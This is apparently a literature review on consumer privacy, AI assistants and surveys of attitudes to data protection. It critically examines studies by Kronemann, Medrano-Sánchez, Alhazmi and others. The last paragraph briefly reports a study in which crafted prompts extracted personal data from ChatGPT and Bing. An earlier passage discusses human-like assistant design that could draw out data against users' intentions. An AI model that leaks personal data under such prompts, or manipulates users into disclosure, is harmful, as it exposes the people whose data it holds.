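Kronemann and colleagues cite the *Journal of Management Analytics* article five times, always for background. Besides the points about data and the GDPR, they cite it and three other works for the claim that privacy and security have become consumers' main concerns about the internet, algorithms and data. Only a survey could establish what worries people most, and the article appears to be a review, so its support for this claim probably comes from other people's findings.

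Voloch and Hirschprung (2026) cite the article in *Both ends of artificial intelligence impacting privacy*, a review of 94 papers. In one sentence, they describe it as discussing evolving attitudes to AI, privacy and regulation and emphasising "ethical alignment". This description is loose, because the abstract discusses customers and self-regulation but doesn't mention ethics. They classify the article under machine learning, alongside papers on encryption and medical imaging.

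Neither paper tests or disputes anything in the article. Neither mentions its boldest claim, which is about what determines how the tech sector operates.

### The privacy calculus and the personalisation-privacy paradox

Kronemann and colleagues ask how AI can influence what consumers disclose. They start from the privacy calculus, the theory that people weigh the expected benefits of disclosing data against the privacy risks, and disclose if the benefits seem larger. Suppose a digital assistant asks for access to a man's calendar. He would get reminders and travel times, but the company might use his appointments, including those at a clinic, to target advertising at him. According to the theory, he agrees if the reminders and travel times are worth more to him than avoiding that risk.

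The theory that people weigh benefits against risks when sharing data makes some sensible predictions, such as that a bigger discount will bring in more data. But it assumes that people control their information and can judge the risks, and Kronemann and colleagues acknowledge that consumers often can't find out where a company stores their data or who can see it. The theory is also too easy to apply afterwards, because a researcher can always say that anyone who agreed to share data must have valued the benefits more. A real test has to measure how people see the benefits and risks before they decide.

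Kronemann and colleagues also use the personalisation-privacy paradox, in which people like personalised services but are uneasy about the data collection behind them. For example, a person can want calendar reminders and dislike the data collection without contradicting himself. This differs from the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but share their data anyway. In studies of online advertising that Kronemann and colleagues cite, personalised advertisements got more clicks, but too much personalisation reduced trust and raised privacy concerns.

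### Why people might confide in an AI assistant

Kronemann and colleagues add anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in things, to these ideas. Companies encourage it by giving an assistant a name, a voice or a face. Kronemann and colleagues propose that human-like design and personalisation make people more willing to disclose information to a digital assistant, while privacy concern makes them less willing. They also propose that the first two improve people's attitude to the assistant and that privacy concern worsens it. Their seventh and last proposition is that these changes in attitude in turn affect disclosure. For example, a customer may tell an assistant more because its friendly voice makes her like it.

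The proposition about human-like design draws on older research by Nass and Moon, who found that people treat a computer as a social partner if it gives even minimal social cues, such as asking questions or sharing information. People then feel obliged to share something in return, as they would in a conversation.

This fits badly with the privacy calculus, because a warm voice doesn't make the customer's data any safer and isn't much of a reward. If it gets her to disclose more, she is acting out of social habit as well as weighing benefits and risks. Kronemann and colleagues present human-like design to companies as an opportunity to collect data. From the customer's side it looks closer to manipulation, and one of the researchers' questions for future research is how AI could get consumers to share data "against their intentions".

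The propositions are also simpler than the evidence that Kronemann and colleagues review. They describe research in which robots that looked too human made people uneasy, and studies in which human-like service robots put customers off by seeming to threaten human identity. Human likeness may therefore increase disclosure up to a point and then reduce it, but they propose only a positive effect. More surprisingly, they leave the connection between personalisation and privacy concern for future research, although it is central to the personalisation-privacy paradox.

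The model doesn't include trust, one of Mazurek and Małagocka's three Ts, as a separate factor either. It probably should, since Kronemann and colleagues cite a study of voice assistants in India in which perceived privacy risk affected people's willingness to adopt the technology only through trust.

Kronemann and colleagues did not test their propositions and say that testing is the next step. To test the first, a researcher could randomly assign people to either an assistant that has a name and makes small talk or a plain one, give everyone the same task, and compare how much personal information they type in. This would measure behaviour, whereas most of the propositions concern what people intend to disclose.

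### Views of AI and views of data protection

In *Between innovation and risk*, Medrano-Sánchez, Ruiz-Ramírez and Ayllon (2026) compared people's views of AI with their views of data protection. They surveyed 101 university-educated professionals living in Mexico City in 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with 24 statements on a five-point scale. Half the statements were about AI, including how well respondents understood it, whether they used it and whether they thought it was ethical. The other half were about data protection, including knowledge of the law, perceived risks, and confidence in institutions and safeguards.

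Respondents who had a good view of AI tended to have a good view of data protection too. Of the 35 respondents with a poor view of AI, 25 also had a poor view of data protection and none had a good one. Of the 23 with a good view of AI, 15 had a good view of data protection and only two had a poor one. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.635, where 0 means no consistent upward or downward relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

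That is a fairly strong association for a survey of attitudes, but some of it probably comes from the questionnaire. One AI statement was that AI systems operate transparently and ethically, and one data protection statement was that institutions using AI adequately protect the respondent's personal information. Anyone who distrusts how institutions use AI will disagree with both. All 24 statements were also worded positively, so respondents who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both halves.

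Medrano-Sánchez and colleagues say they used respondents' total scores throughout, but the correlation they report is exactly the one given by their published table of poor, average and good ratings. They seem to have sorted respondents into these three groups before calculating the correlation, which loses much of the detail. The correlation between the full scores could be higher or lower.

The association was weakest for legal knowledge, at 0.380, and strongest for confidence in safeguards, at 0.669. Medrano-Sánchez and colleagues infer that some respondents trusted AI without being fully informed about privacy law. That seems plausible, although respondents reported how much they knew and were not tested.

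Medrano-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association, not a cause, so their study cannot show whether stricter data protection would make people more willing to use AI. Good data protection might make people more comfortable with AI, or people who like AI might assume that their data is protected. A general trust in institutions could also produce both views. The researchers recruited volunteers online and did not record age or gender, so they could not check whether younger respondents, for example, were more positive about everything.

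### What worries people about AI

Voloch and Hirschprung summarise several studies of attitudes to AI and privacy. Kelley and colleagues surveyed people in ten countries and found worries about state surveillance and unauthorised use of data. Xing and colleagues compared posts on Twitter and Weibo, its Chinese counterpart, and found that Americans were more worried about AI's threat to privacy, while Chinese users were more optimistic. But people who post about AI don't represent the population of either country, and Chinese users may be careful about what they criticise in public.

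Zarifis and colleagues studied health insurance that uses AI and found that people trusted the service less when they could see that it used AI. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it complicates the advice to be transparent, because it is another case in which openness could reduce disclosure, at least at first.

People can also know what happens to their data without being able to do anything about it. In *Perception of Digital Privacy Protection*, Alhazmi, Imran and Abu Alsheikh (2024) asked 776 people how well their governments protected eight rights taken from the GDPR. Respondents rated the right to be informed highest and their ability to grant or withdraw consent lowest. Alhazmi and colleagues call the latter the right to object, although the GDPR treats the two separately. The questions were about data held by governments,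 but if people feel the same way about companies, clearer privacy notices will not deal with their main complaint.

The same survey suggests that many people care more about their own privacy than about other people's. About 82% wanted their government to enforce strict privacy rules on domestic companies that collected their data, whatever the economic or crime-prevention benefits. Yet 70% thought the government should let those companies collect data on people living abroad if their own country would benefit. Researchers would miss this difference if they asked people only about their own data.

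### Stated concern and actual disclosure

In Poland, Rudnicka, Kaczorowska-Spychalska and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 1,002 adult internet users. Advanced users of technology were more concerned about ethics and safety but were ready to disclose personal data if they saw some benefit, as the privacy calculus would predict. Their greater concern counts against the idea that people worry about technology mainly because they don't understand it. The survey covered technology in general, though, and recorded what people said they would do.

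Younger people seem to use AI without trusting it much, like many respondents in the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues. Kacperska, Stefanczyk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 323 members of Generation Z, which they define as people born between 1995 and 2010. The respondents often used AI in everyday life, but they had limited trust in it and were highly aware of privacy protection. They may have used AI mostly for things they didn't mind a company knowing about.

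Paliński (2021), in a University of Warsaw working paper, treats the privacy paradox as well established, but Kronemann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which privacy concern predicted how much people shared. Both can be true, because worried people may share less than others do and still share far more than their survey answers would suggest.

The mismatch may also come partly from how researchers ask about privacy. Alhazmi and colleagues cite research by Goel and colleagues, who found that people may disclose information in one area because they are less concerned about privacy there than in general. Someone can be very worried about "online privacy" and not mind if a music service knows what she listens to. Asking her about the music service would better predict what she is willing to share with it.

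Companies that run chatbots often don't have to ask for personal data. A customer who wants advice about a rash, a debt or a divorce describes the problem, and the more detail she gives, the better the advice is likely to be. Mazurek and Małagocka's advice to request only relevant data doesn't help much, because the customer decides what to type. She may also type things she would refuse to give a company that asked for them. Chatbot companies collect conversations, which people in the Swiss experiment by Ackermann and colleagues were far less willing to share than data on how they paid.

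Voloch and Hirschprung describe a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues used specially written prompts to extract personal data from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Those versions are long out of date, and a customer today has no practical way to check whether the chatbot she uses has the same weakness.
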